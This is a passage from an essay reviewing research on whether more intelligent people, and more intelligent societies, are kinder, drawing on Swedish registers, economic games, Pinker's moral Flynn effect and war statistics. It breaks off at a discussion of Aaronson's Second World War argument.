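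When Elinder and Erixson treated the twins as unrelated individuals, one standard deviation of intelligence went with 7.6 points more giving and 12.9 points more voting, much as in the whole population. When they compared twin brothers with each other, the figures fell to 4.7 and 4.8, so roughly 60% of the link with giving and less than 40% of the link with voting remained. The estimate for cars barely changed, but it was uncertain. It was only just statistically significant in the working paper, and according to Petrova it is no longer significant in the published version.

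Neither version of the study found that the brighter twin gives more because he has a higher income. In the working paper, adjusting for education, income, marriage and children together hardly changed the twin estimates, though in the published version education accounts for part of the association. Schooling itself may not be responsible, however. Elinder's report also covers a Swedish reform of the 1950s and 1960s that lengthened compulsory schooling and put more emphasis on good citizenship. Pupils from the new schools were no more generous or tolerant than those from the old ones, and no more likely to vote or give blood.

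Twin comparisons leave several things uncontrolled. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth, so their sample mixes identical twins with fraternal ones, who are no more alike genetically than ordinary brothers. Genes that affect both intelligence and generosity could therefore still produce part of the result. *Learning to give*, an analysis of siblings in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, supports this concern, since it found that both genes and shared family background contribute to the association between education and prosocial behaviour. One twin may also have had a difficult birth, a serious illness or a bad set of friends when the other did not. The military psychologists did not assess how warm-hearted conscripts were, so their assessments would not show a difference in empathy between the brothers.

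Tracking the same people over time avoids the problem of genes, because each person is compared with an earlier self who had the same genes and childhood. Elinder and Erixson cite a study by Russell James (2011) that followed older Americans and found that those whose mental abilities declined became less likely to give to charity. Mental decline often comes with illness, and with relatives taking over the chequebook, so this isn't a clean test either, but the result agrees with the twin evidence.

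### Violent crime

Refraining from harm is a large part of kindness, and the Swedish registers also show a clear link here. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) checked whether 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 had been convicted of a violent crime up to 2009. Violent crime included homicide, assault, robbery, threats, kidnapping and arson, but not sexual offences. Among full brothers, 6.6% had been convicted, and they had scored on average 0.72 SDs, or about 11 IQ points, lower on the test than the other brothers.

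Frisell and colleagues used a probit model, which assumes that each man has an unseen propensity to be convicted and is convicted if it passes a threshold. Their main result is a coefficient of −0.19, which means that the propensity falls by 0.19 SDs of its unexplained part with each step up the nine bands. Together with the overall rate of 6.6%, this implies a violent conviction rate of about 6% in the middle band, 11% two bands lower, 2 or 3% two bands higher and 1% in the top band. Even in the lowest band, roughly four men in five would have no violent conviction.

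Family income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the home town explained almost none of this. Adjusting for all three moved the coefficient only from −0.19 to −0.18. Comparing brothers made more difference:

| Pairs compared | As individuals | Between brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 |

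The more the brothers had in common, the more the association shrank. It is tempting to conclude that family background accounts for nearly half of it, but part of the shrinkage comes from the test itself. Good and bad luck on the day of the test is not something brothers share, whereas they do share much of their ability. So luck makes up a larger part of the difference between two brothers than of the difference between two strangers, and it dilutes the association. If nothing else were going on, the coefficient for full brothers should be

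−0.19 × (*R* − *s*) / (*R* × (1 − *s*))

where *s* is the correlation between brothers' scores, 0.49, and *R* is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variance in scores that isn't luck. With a reliability of 0.9 this gives −0.17, and with 0.8 it gives −0.14. To get down to the observed −0.10, the reliability would have to be between 0.6 and 0.7, which Frisell and colleagues consider improbably low for this test. So family background does matter, but it probably explains less than the raw shrinkage suggests.

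Frisell and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the remaining association. Comparing brothers reduces the influence of anything they share more closely than intelligence, such as their upbringing. It does not reduce the influence of traits in which brothers are about as similar as they are in intelligence, and impulsiveness is probably one of these. If the less intelligent brother also tends to be more impulsive, his impulsiveness may explain his conviction. The comparison even magnifies the influence of anything brothers share less closely than intelligence. The same warnings apply to Elinder and Erixson's twins. Genes remain a plausible common cause here too. In records of more than a million Swedish men, sons of fathers with a criminal history had somewhat lower cognitive ability, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal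 History* attributes this to genes that father and son share rather than to the father's behaviour.

Newer studies have found much the same pattern. Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025) describes research on nearly 500,000 Swedish men who had a parent with a criminal conviction, some of whom were followed for 48 years. Those with higher cognitive ability were less likely to be convicted themselves, and the same was true in the general population. Many of these men are also in Frisell and colleagues' data, so the study is not a fully independent check. A Finnish study, *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, is independent and covers everyone born in Finland in a given period. Thompson (2015) quotes its finding that people in the lowest three of nine intelligence bands were 3.6 times as likely as those in the highest three to have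 a felony conviction by the age of 21.

### Do convictions measure cruelty, or getting caught?

Less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify, less deceptive and worse at handling an interrogation. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of their result. If it explained all of it, intelligent men would be just as violent as others but better at avoiding punishment.

Some studies ask people about crimes the police don't know of. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, compared 13-year-olds in New Zealand who had a police record for delinquency, those who were delinquent but had no record, and those who weren't delinquent. The two delinquent groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than the rest. If intelligence mainly helped young people escape detection, the undetected delinquents should have scored higher than those with a record. *Intelligence and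 Crime*, an encyclopedia article, describes a study by Lynam and colleagues of 430 boys in Pittsburgh, in which IQ correlated −0.22 with the offences the boys reported. Those who admitted to serious offences, such as breaking into houses or selling drugs, scored 8 to 10 points lower than the others.

These results make it unlikely that evasion is the whole explanation. But they concern young adolescents, and shoplifting at 13 takes less cunning than fraud or murder at 40. The more intelligent adolescents may also have been more careful about what they told researchers.

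The larger problem is that court convictions are a poor measure of cruelty. Much violent crime comes from temper, drink or desperation, and the offender may be sorry the next morning. Some of the worst cruelty is legal, or is committed by people no court will ever try. A foreman who torments his workers isn't in the crime register, nor is an official who signs an order to let a village starve. Intelligent people more often reach positions where they can do that sort of harm, so conviction records could make them look gentler than they are. The Swedish and Finnish data do show that more intelligent men commit less of the violence that courts punish. That benefits the people around them, even if some of the difference comes from having more to lose.

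### Games with strangers

Laboratory games let researchers watch people choose between their own gain and somebody else's. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the players. If there are four players and the experimenter doubles the pot, a player gets back half a krona for each krona he puts in, and the other three together gain one and a half. Each player therefore earns most by putting in nothing, even though the group earns most when everyone puts in everything. When people play only once and never meet again, they can't hope for a favour in return, so generosity is harder to explain as self-interest.

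The results for intelligence go in every direction. Elinder and Erixson sort nine earlier studies, most of them experiments of this kind:

| Link between intelligence and generosity | Studies |
|---|---|
| Negative | Ben-Ner and colleagues (2004), Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), Cueva and colleagues (2016) |
| None | Brandstätter and Güth (2002), Benjamin and colleagues (2013) |
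| Positive | Millet and Dewitte (2007), Chen and colleagues (2013), Guo and colleagues (2019) |

Counting studies this way is crude, and some of the disagreement is probably chance. Chen and colleagues, for example, studied 96 people, and PsyBlog reports that those with higher math scores on an American college entrance test gave more away. In a sample that small, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. If the true correlation were 0.1, about one such study in six would find a negative correlation by chance. The studies also measured different things. Guo and colleagues studied 518 undergraduates, and Tyshko (2020), in *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*, describes the result as one about everyday behavior. Kanazawa and Fontaine used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the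 other, and the more intelligent players betrayed more often.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. A player who puts money into the pot may be generous or may have misunderstood the rules, and intelligent players misunderstand less. That alone could produce a negative link between intelligence and contributions, even with no difference in kindness. But an intelligent player may also guess that the experiment is about generosity and act generously. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2025) found that intelligence also doesn't predict whether players cooperate in the first round of repeated games. The games give no good reason to expect more intelligent people to be either kinder or less kind to a stranger they will never meet again.

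### Donations and volunteering by people's own account

In *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, a study from the website Clearer Thinking, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found no link between IQ and charitable behavior. They asked 662 people how much money they had given to charitable causes in the past year and how many hours they had volunteered for a charity in the past three months. IQ correlated 0.01 with money given and −0.06 with hours volunteered. Taking income into account didn't change the conclusion. Erceg and colleagues note that this contradicts most other research and offer no explanation.

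Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the Swedish correlation of 0.19 and the result for money in the sample of Erceg and colleagues, because with 662 people the margin of error is only about 0.08. Memory may explain part of it, since people don't remember exactly what they gave last year and some exaggerate. A correlation with sums of money can also depend heavily on a few very large donors, but Elinder and Erixson found a positive link with amounts too, so that can't be the full explanation. The two populations may also simply differ. On balance the Swedish tax records deserve more weight, since they cover over a million people and don't rely on memory, but they come from one rich and orderly country where giving by standing payment is easy.

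The figure for volunteering is indistinguishable from zero. Elinder and Erixson mention volunteering as a way in which less intelligent people might be just as prosocial, or more so, though they also cite a study by Kevin Denny (2003) in which more literate people volunteered more. Registers don't record who sits with a dying parent, is patient with a difficult child or helps a neighbour move house. The acts they do record mostly involve institutions and paperwork, which intelligent people handle well, so the best data may well overstate how much kinder intelligent people are.

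### Effect sizes by kind of conduct

The table puts the results on one scale as far as possible. The correlations for yes-or-no outcomes are conversions like the one shown above for giving, and the same method turns the 0.72 SD gap for violent convictions into −0.18. In the last two rows, a negative correlation means that more intelligent people tend to do less harm.

| Conduct | Source | People | Correlation with intelligence | How much remains between brothers |
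|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity (tax records) | Elinder and Erixson | 1,265,135 men | 0.19 | About 60% |
| Voted (electoral rolls) | Elinder and Erixson | 856,795 men | 0.26 | Under 40% |
| Eco-friendly car in the household | Elinder and Erixson | 1,265,135 men | 0.05 | Uncertain |
| Money donated (self-reported) | Erceg and colleagues | 662 | 0.01 | Not tested |
| Hours volunteered (self-reported) | Erceg and colleagues | 662 | −0.06 | Not tested |
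| Generosity, mostly in one-shot games | Nine studies that Elinder and Erixson list | Varies | Negative in four, none in two, positive in three | Not tested |
| Violent conviction | Frisell and colleagues | 238,390 full brothers | −0.18 | About half |
| Delinquency (self-reported) | Lynam and colleagues, in *Intelligence and Crime* | 430 boys | −0.22 | Not tested |

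## Why would intelligence make people kinder, or crueller?

More intelligent Swedish men give to charity more often and have fewer convictions for violence, yet intelligent people don't describe themselves as more agreeable than others do. Perhaps intelligence changes what people do without changing how much they care. That depends on the causes, and Elinder and Erixson list several that other researchers have proposed. Intelligent people may see more clearly how helping others benefits the helper, understand other people better, or reason their way to impartial principles. They may also find it easier to be generous, or use generosity to display their ability. Schooling is another possible cause. Any of these could produce a positive correlation in an ordinary population, so the correlation alone doesn't show which ones are at work. But they would lead to different behaviour in some circumstances,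 such as when the other person can't return a favour.

### When does cooperation pay a selfish player?

The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect, and earns points as follows:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
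|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. So two selfish strangers who will never meet again both defect and get 25 points each, when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that after every round there is a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. On average the pair will play four rounds, the present one and three more. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good. The player can expect:

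- from always cooperating, 48 × 4 = 192 points
- from defecting at once, 50 + 25 × 3 = 125 points

Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 23 in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperation pays when

48 / (1 − δ) > 50 + 25δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ > 0.08

A selfish player who thinks ahead will cooperate without caring about the partner, but will stop if the chance of another round falls below 8% or the partner won't retaliate. Against someone who always cooperates, defecting every time earns 50 × 4 = 200 points, while cooperating earns 192. This kind of foresight gives a selfish player a reason to treat people well only if they can retaliate.

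Real players also have to guess what sort of partner they have. Cooperating with a habitual defector loses 13 points in the first round (12 instead of 25), while cooperating with a conditional cooperator gains 67 points overall (192 instead of 125). Cooperating is therefore worth the risk if at least 13/80 of possible partners, about 16%, are conditional cooperators. If the chance of another round is only 50%, the gain shrinks to 21 points and the necessary share rises to 13/34, or about 38%.

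### Groups sorted by intelligence

Proto and colleagues recruited 792 students at the University of Warwick across all versions of the experiment. On the first day the students took Raven's matrices, a test of finding patterns in shapes. The researchers then sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, without telling them how the groups were chosen, and brought them back two days later to play within their group. Each student played many repeated games, each with a new partner.

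With a 75% chance of another round, the higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring groups. Proto and colleagues estimate that by the last five games, 44% of players in the lower-scoring groups were always defecting, compared with 4% in the higher-scoring groups. Always defecting earned players in the lower-scoring groups about 29 points a round, when conditional cooperation would have earned them about 36. More than half of their partners were cooperating at least conditionally, and only 16% needed to be for conditional cooperation to earn more.

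The researchers also ran the game with the same payoffs but only a 50% chance of another round. Cooperation was low in most groups, whatever their scores. In the higher-scoring groups, about 60% of players always defected and 40% cooperated conditionally. That is close to the 38% of conditional cooperators at which the two strategies would earn the same, and they did earn almost the same. One of the four higher-scoring groups reached high cooperation, which isn't surprising so close to a tipping point. But if higher scorers were generally inclined to cooperate, the other three groups would have cooperated too.

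Intelligence seems to have worked largely by preventing mistakes. After a round in which both players had cooperated, players with lower intelligence scores were more likely to defect for an extra 2 points, although this fitted none of the strategies that Proto and colleagues identified. They compare it to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. The higher- and lower-scoring groups did equally well in the stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains, even briefly, by abandoning a cooperating partner.

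Kindness appears to explain little of the difference. When the researchers asked players afterwards why they had cooperated, the higher scorers were no more likely to say that it was right or that it felt nice. In separate sessions, Proto and colleagues grouped people by agreeableness instead. The more agreeable groups began about 10 percentage points more cooperative, but most of that lead disappeared as play went on. Intelligence made a difference later, after players had learned which choices earned them more.

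Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, had already found a similar pattern by comparing repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test. Jones argues that people with higher IQs are more patient and quicker to work out what game they are playing. The experiment that sorted students within one university is a better test of this pattern, because universities differ in many other ways, including how well their students know one another.

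Some findings are hard to explain by self-interest. Proto and colleagues describe a study by Burks and colleagues (2009) of a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may send some back. The game then ends, so a selfish second player would return nothing. More intelligent second players returned more when the first had been generous, and less when the first had been mean. They may have had a stronger sense of fair exchange, though that would do little to make them kinder to people with nothing to give.

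### Unequal partners

People of different ability usually mix in daily life. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg that compared groups sorted by intelligence with mixed groups. Lower-scoring players cooperated more and earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, apparently because they learned from the higher-scoring players that cooperation paid. Higher-scoring players earned somewhat less than they did among themselves, and were less willing to resume cooperating after a partner had defected. Average earnings were higher in the mixed groups.

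Players in that experiment did not know their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021) told some players roughly how their own score compared with their partner's. A hundred people played the prisoner's dilemma described above, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. By the tenth game, players given the comparison cooperated in the first round about 15 percentage points less often than the others. The gap narrowed in the second half of the session, as players learned that defecting cost them money.

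Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the drop to the higher-scoring player in each pair. This is uncertain, because in the first half of the session the estimated drop was about as large among the lower-scoring players, and a hundred people are too few to tell whether the two groups differed. The lower-scoring players more clearly lost out. Their odds of ending the first round with the betrayed cooperator's 12 points rose by 80%, with no such rise for the higher-scoring players. The more intelligent players may have been greedy for the 50 points or afraid of getting 12 themselves. In the published article, Lambrecht and colleagues (2024) favour the second explanation, distrust. The higher scorers' first-round earnings did not rise, so if they were trying to exploit their partners, they did not succeed.

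### Understanding other people, for good or ill

A second proposal is that intelligent people are better at grasping what others need and feel. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, tested this on Chinese undergraduates, using Raven's matrices and questionnaires about helping, empathy and moral identity (how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image). Tyshko reports that taking another's perspective, sympathetic concern and moral identity each explained part of the link between intelligence and helping. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, found the same link among 759 students, and empathy may help explain it.

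Such an analysis multiplies two estimates:

effect through empathy = (rise in empathy per SD of intelligence) × (rise in helping per unit of empathy, at equal intelligence)

The multiplication depends on a causal order that a single survey can't establish. Students who help a lot may come to think of themselves as empathetic. The students also rated their own empathy and helping, so anyone with a flattering view of themselves would score high on both. The first factor is also probably small in most populations, since the larger collections of data show little or no correlation between intelligence and compassion.

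Insight into other people is also useful to those who don't care about them, as psychopathy shows. Lambrecht and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that ordinary people, too, use information about others to their own advantage. In the battle of the sexes game, two players earn points only if they agree on one of two options, and each prefers a different one. When a player's preferred option was worth 48 points to them and the other 25, players who could see that they had the higher intelligence test score insisted on their preferred option more often. The pairs then agreed less often, and the lower-scoring players earned less.

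But when the worse agreement was worth only 12 points, the higher-scoring players gave way more often than they did without the information, and the lower-scoring players earned more. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the large inequality made it natural to let the less able player take the better share, perhaps as compensation. The same knowledge about a partner therefore had opposite effects in the two games, leading to pushiness in one and concessions in the other. Insisting on a favourite is also much milder than cruelty, and the experiment involved only small sums.

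### Is generosity cheaper for the able, or a way to show off?

Elinder and Erixson cite an argument by Bryan, Jeon-Slaughter and Kang (2003) that intelligent people can better afford to give because they can more easily earn the money back. The Swedish data offer little support for the simplest version of this argument, since higher incomes did not explain the link. The argument also can't explain why intelligent men vote more, since voting takes time, and an hour of a high earner's time is usually worth more. Confidence about future earnings might still lead people to give more, and current income doesn't measure that confidence very well.

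Millet and Dewitte built a further argument on the same idea in *Altruistic behavior as a costly signal of general intelligence*. In biology, a costly signal is a display that others can believe because only those with the advertised quality can easily afford it. Suppose that a reputation for ability is worth 100 units to anybody who gets it. Suppose also that a certain gift sets an able person back by 60 units in the long run, because that person soon recovers the money, and a less able person by 120. Then

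60 < 100 < 120

and only the able person profits from giving. Onlookers can therefore take the gift as a sign of ability. Millet and Dewitte report that unconditional altruism did go with general intelligence, as the theory predicts. But so do most of the other theories. A more telling test would be whether intelligent people lose their lead in generosity when nobody is watching.

The Swedish register suggests that intelligent people don't give to show off, or at least not entirely, because only the charity and the tax agency can see a standing monthly payment. People do sometimes give for show. *Altruistic behavior as a mating signal* (Dolan, 2024) describes an online charity game in which heterosexual players put in more time when their partner was of the opposite sex. That experiment was about courtship, though, and gives no reason to think that intelligent people show off more than others.

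Even if generosity evolved as a form of display, a generous person needn't have display in mind. Evolution can explain why parents love their children, and the love is still real. Likewise, someone whose ancestors gained status by giving may sincerely care that a stranger is hungry.

### Schooling

Intelligent people spend longer in education, where they may learn to be generous. Uppsala University quoted Erixson as saying that education plays an important role in the Swedish results. But according to Elinder and Erixson's published abstract, most of the relationship remains after adjustment for factors such as education, so education probably accounts for less than half of it.

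Even that part is hard to interpret. Schools teach pupils about civic duties and the problems of people unlike themselves, as PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* points out. But young people who stay in education may have been more public-spirited to begin with. The Swedish reform that lengthened compulsory schooling did not make pupils more generous, though university might have effects that an extra year or so of compulsory school does not, as the study of parents suggested for social attitudes. Schooling will also make pupils kinder only where the school encourages kindness.

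### From one's own interests to everyone's

The causes so far work through rewards, existing sympathies or other people's teaching, but the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) proposed one that would work through reasoning itself. People who live in groups have to justify their actions to one another, and "because it suits me" persuades nobody else. So they look for reasons others could accept, such as the principle that anyone in need should get help. Once they accept such a reason, they will find it hard to explain why it should apply only to their own family or village. A clear thinker will notice that, from an impartial point of view, their own pain is no worse than similar pain in anyone else.

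Evolution would seem to work against intelligence making people kinder to strangers, since helping strangers uses up resources. Singer's answer, as Elinder and Erixson explain, is that concern for strangers could be a side effect of intelligence. If intelligence helps survival and reproduction more than the resulting altruism harms them, natural selection can favour the two together.

The prisoner's dilemma can test this. An impartial player counts the partner's points equally with their own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives the two of them 48 + 48 = 96 points in total, and defecting gives 50 + 12 = 62. If the partner defects, cooperating gives 12 + 50 = 62 and defecting gives 25 + 25 = 50. So an impartial player cooperates every time, however unlikely another round is. The higher-scoring students at Warwick mostly did not cooperate when the chance of another round was 50%. The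 test is fairly weak, because students playing for a few pounds may regard the game as a contest, much as kind people bluff at poker.

Other evidence for Singer's view is mixed. The Swedish test of logical reasoning was among the best predictors of giving to charity, and many of those gifts went to strangers who could never repay them. But fluid intelligence had no link with valuing benevolence or universalism among Australian job applicants. In Dolan's report on moral foundations, good reasoners put less weight on loyalty and purity, as Singer's view would predict, since both favour the in-group. But they also put less weight on care, which his view would not predict. It is a separate, philosophical question whether an impartial conclusion can move someone who doesn't already care about others.

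### Deceit and self-justification

Intelligence could also make people worse. In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes writers who suspect that betrayal makes better use of intelligence than cooperation does, because betrayal takes trickery. Collins replies with Jones's findings, but they only partly answer the objection, because each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma soon sees what the other has done, which leaves little room for deceit. Much of the harm that clever people do, such as fraud, depends on the victim finding out late or never.

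One-shot games come closer to that situation, because betrayal has no consequences in them. Kanazawa and Fontaine's *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner’s dilemma game* explains its finding by proposing that human brains evolved where truly anonymous encounters were very rare. Most people therefore behave as if someone might find out, while more intelligent people are more likely to realise that nobody will. If that is right, some ordinary decency depends on people not noticing what they could get away with. However, intelligent players have been more generous in other one-shot games, so this effect of intelligence is possible but not established.

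Self-justification threatens Singer's argument in particular. A person who would rather keep their money can look for reasons to think that a charity is wasteful or that the strangers it helps are to blame for their own troubles, and an able person will find more of these reasons. Singer's reasoner asks whether their own group differs from outsiders in any relevant way, but someone with a motive to find a difference usually can. Some of the best-educated men in the American South wrote learned defences of slavery, and their skill in argument made them more useful to slaveholders.

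### What each cause needs in order to work

The causes that might make intelligent people kinder differ in what they require besides intelligence, and therefore in whom they protect.

| Cause | What it needs besides intelligence | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing the rewards of cooperation | Partners of similar power who can repay and retaliate | With people who are helpless, or whom one won't meet again |
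| Displaying ability | Onlookers whose opinion is worth having | When nobody is watching |
| Understanding other people | Existing concern for them | With people one doesn't care about, and there it can serve manipulation |
| Being able to afford generosity | Existing concern for others | When the cost is too large to recover |
| Schooling | Teachers who encourage kindness | With groups that the school ignores or despises |
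| Reasoning impartially | Nothing further, if Singer is right | Where self-interest distorts the reasoning, or its conclusion fails to motivate |

The first cause, the only one that requires no kindness, has the best experimental evidence. Impartial reasoning would extend kindness to the most people, including those who can neither return a favour nor retaliate, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

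Understanding and affordability both make existing wishes more effective. A rough model of that is

effect on others = goodwill × competence

where goodwill is negative for someone who wishes others harm. If competence doubles, a well-meaning person does twice as much good and a malicious one twice as much harm. Since most people wish others mildly well, the average effect improves, and researchers would find a positive correlation between intelligence and helpful acts even though nobody's motives had changed. The model also implies that conduct should vary more among the highly intelligent, with more of both the best and the worst. The Swedish registers are not a good place to look for this, because the main figures show whether a man gave or had a conviction for violence, and not how much good or harm he did in his life.

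## Are more intelligent societies and species less cruel?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century. The philosopher James Flynn noticed this in the early 1980s, because test publishers kept resetting their scales as each generation got more of the same questions right. A typical person of 1910 would have an IQ of about 70 by modern standards, which set the average at 100. Murder, legal slavery and judicial torture have also become much rarer over the past few centuries. If the rise in scores, known as the Flynn effect, helped cause this decline, intelligence might make whole societies kinder even though it is only weakly related to kindness among people within a society.

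### Pinker's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He assumes that reasoners care about their own welfare and live among other reasoners who can affect it and follow their arguments. From this he argues, much as Singer does, that people who reason with one another will come to reject violence. Pinker thinks that schooling, literacy and travel gave people more practice at reasoning this way. He mentions Theodore Roosevelt and the young Winston Churchill, who were in many ways enlightened about their own people but wrote with open contempt about American Indians and the people of India. Today's schools teach children to see through that kind of prejudice.

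Scores rose most on questions that require abstract reasoning, such as what a pound and an inch have in common. People who are used to looking past surface differences may find it easier to see a foreigner as someone like themselves. Pinker called this possibility a "moral Flynn effect" and said only that "the idea is not crazy". Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* goes further and argues that better abstract reasoning has improved moral reasoning about people outside one's own family and group.

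But Pinker accepts that general intelligence, the factor common to all parts of an intelligence test, did not rise. So if the Flynn effect made people kinder, it did so through particular habits of thought that schools and modern work encourage. That would be good news about education, but we would learn much less from it about the effects of greater general intelligence.

### Do the dates match?

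In the fourteenth century about 40 in every 100,000 Europeans died by homicide each year, compared with 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. Most of that fall happened before anyone had taken an intelligence test, and by the early twentieth century the rate in most of Western Europe was already about one or two. Britain had already outlawed the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Pinker can reply that reasoning was improving then too, since philosophers wrote detailed cases against slavery and torture and reformers spread them in pamphlets. But this explanation relies on the spread of arguments, and there are no test scores from the period to check whether people had also become better at reasoning.

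The Swedish conviction records give a rough estimate of how much the Flynn effect should have reduced violence. If about 6% of men of average intelligence have a violent conviction, Frisell and colleagues' model predicts about 21% among men who score 30 points lower, or 12% with the weaker link found between brothers. Violence in 1910 should therefore have been between two and three and a half times as common as it is now. But Western European homicide rates changed little between the early and late twentieth century, even though better surgery was saving many victims who would once have died. Other influences may have pushed violence up and hidden the benefit. It is at least as likely that a gain in test scores from one generation to the next doesn't have the same effect on violence as a difference in scores between brothers.

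The United States fits the argument no better, because intelligence test scores there kept rising while the homicide rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, before falling again. The campaigns for the rights of black people, women, gay people and animals fit better, since they made much of their progress when scores were rising fast. But television, contraception and mass university education also spread in that period, so the timing doesn't show that rising scores caused the progress.

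In some countries scores have since begun to fall. Norwegian conscripts born after the mid-1970s scored lower than those born just before them, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found the decline even between brothers, so changes in which families had children can't explain it. Yet Norway's homicide rate was lower in the 2010s, when these men were adults, than around 1990, and the country introduced same-sex marriage in 2009. The fall in scores was only a few points, and laws may protect moral gains long after their cause has gone, but in this case moral progress did not reverse when scores fell.

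### Has war become less likely?

Pinker counts the absence of war between great powers since the middle of the twentieth century as part of the decline. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, argue that this peace is too short to mean much. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least 5 million came on average 93 years apart. If such wars break out at random and at a constant rate, as the large wars of the past 500 years seem to have done, then

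chance of no such war in 60 years = *e*^(−60/93) ≈ 0.52

Pinker prefers to adjust death tolls for the size of the world's population, which makes ancient wars count for more. On that scale, wars equivalent to 5 million deaths today were about 35 years apart on average, so the chance of 60 years without one is *e*^(−60/35), or about 0.18. The quiet period is therefore somewhat surprising, but only weak evidence that anything has changed.

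Most war deaths also come from a few catastrophes, and the historical record is likely to miss the worst that could happen. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average toll, adjusted for population, is roughly two to three times the average of the wars on record. They conclude that the data are not evidence for or against a real change in the violence of war. In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo again writes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. This objection is strong for war but weak for homicide, where the trend rests on many separate deaths rather than a few enormous events.

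### States, trade and schools

Pinker credits causes besides reason. According to a World Bank blog post, he says that trade, democracy and international institutions give countries less incentive to fight. He also rules out biological evolution as the main cause, because many of the declines in violence took only decades.

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence that government matters. It estimates the share of deaths caused by other people in over 600 human populations, from the Stone Age to the present. The share was about 2% in prehistoric bands and tribes. It was higher in chiefdoms and during most of recorded history, then fell sharply in the modern period, and is now below 2% in states. Pinker's estimate for societies without a state is far higher than the prehistoric figure, at around 15%. Gómez and colleagues attribute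 the difference to their larger sample and to giving more weight to sites with more bodies. They note that present-day bands and tribes do have high rates, perhaps because contact with colonial societies made them more violent.

A state that punishes private violence gives people a reason to refrain from it, whatever their intelligence. It also builds schools, and schooling raises test scores. Peace raises scores too, because children in a war zone miss lessons and meals. Violence could therefore fall for centuries while test scores rose, even if the higher scores did nothing to reduce violence.

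### Why comparisons between countries help so little

Pinker also cites evidence that societies with higher educational and intellectual achievement adopt democracy more readily and have fewer civil wars. Some writers compare countries by average IQ, but the data are very poor. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published the best-known list in 2002. It gave scores for 185 countries but had test results for only 81. For the others, they averaged the scores of neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled.

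Even if test scores were perfectly accurate, differences in wealth and institutions would still complicate comparisons between countries. Rich, well-governed countries have better nutrition, less disease and longer schooling, all of which raise test scores, and they also have better police and courts. There are fewer than 200 countries, and many share a history with their neighbours, so researchers can do little to separate these influences.

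Another problem is the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about individuals from group averages. Suppose three people in each of two countries take the same test, and we count how many strangers each of them helps in a month.

| | Test scores | Strangers helped | Average score | Average number helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, after a civil war | 80, 90, 100 | 3, 2, 1 | 90 | 2 |
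| Country B, long at peace | 100, 110, 120 | 7, 6, 5 | 110 | 6 |

People in Country B score higher and help more strangers on average. Going by the two countries' averages, every 10 extra points go with helping two more strangers, but within each country they go with helping one fewer. Pooling all six people doesn't reveal the negative relationship within each country, because the pooled correlation is still positive, at 0.48. Of the two people who scored 100, the one in Country A helps one stranger and the one in Country B helps seven, so their scores can't explain the difference.

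The same mistake is possible with the Flynn effect, since Britain changed in many other ways between 1910 and 2010. The Swedish registers are better evidence because they let us compare people who lived under the same laws at the same time.

### Did the cleverer side win the Second World War?

Aaronson calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". In his view, the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent people. He lists John von Neumann, Alan Turing, Enrico Fermi and many other scientists who worked for the Allies. He says the Nazis who had doctorates were mostly mediocrities who resented their better colleagues, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

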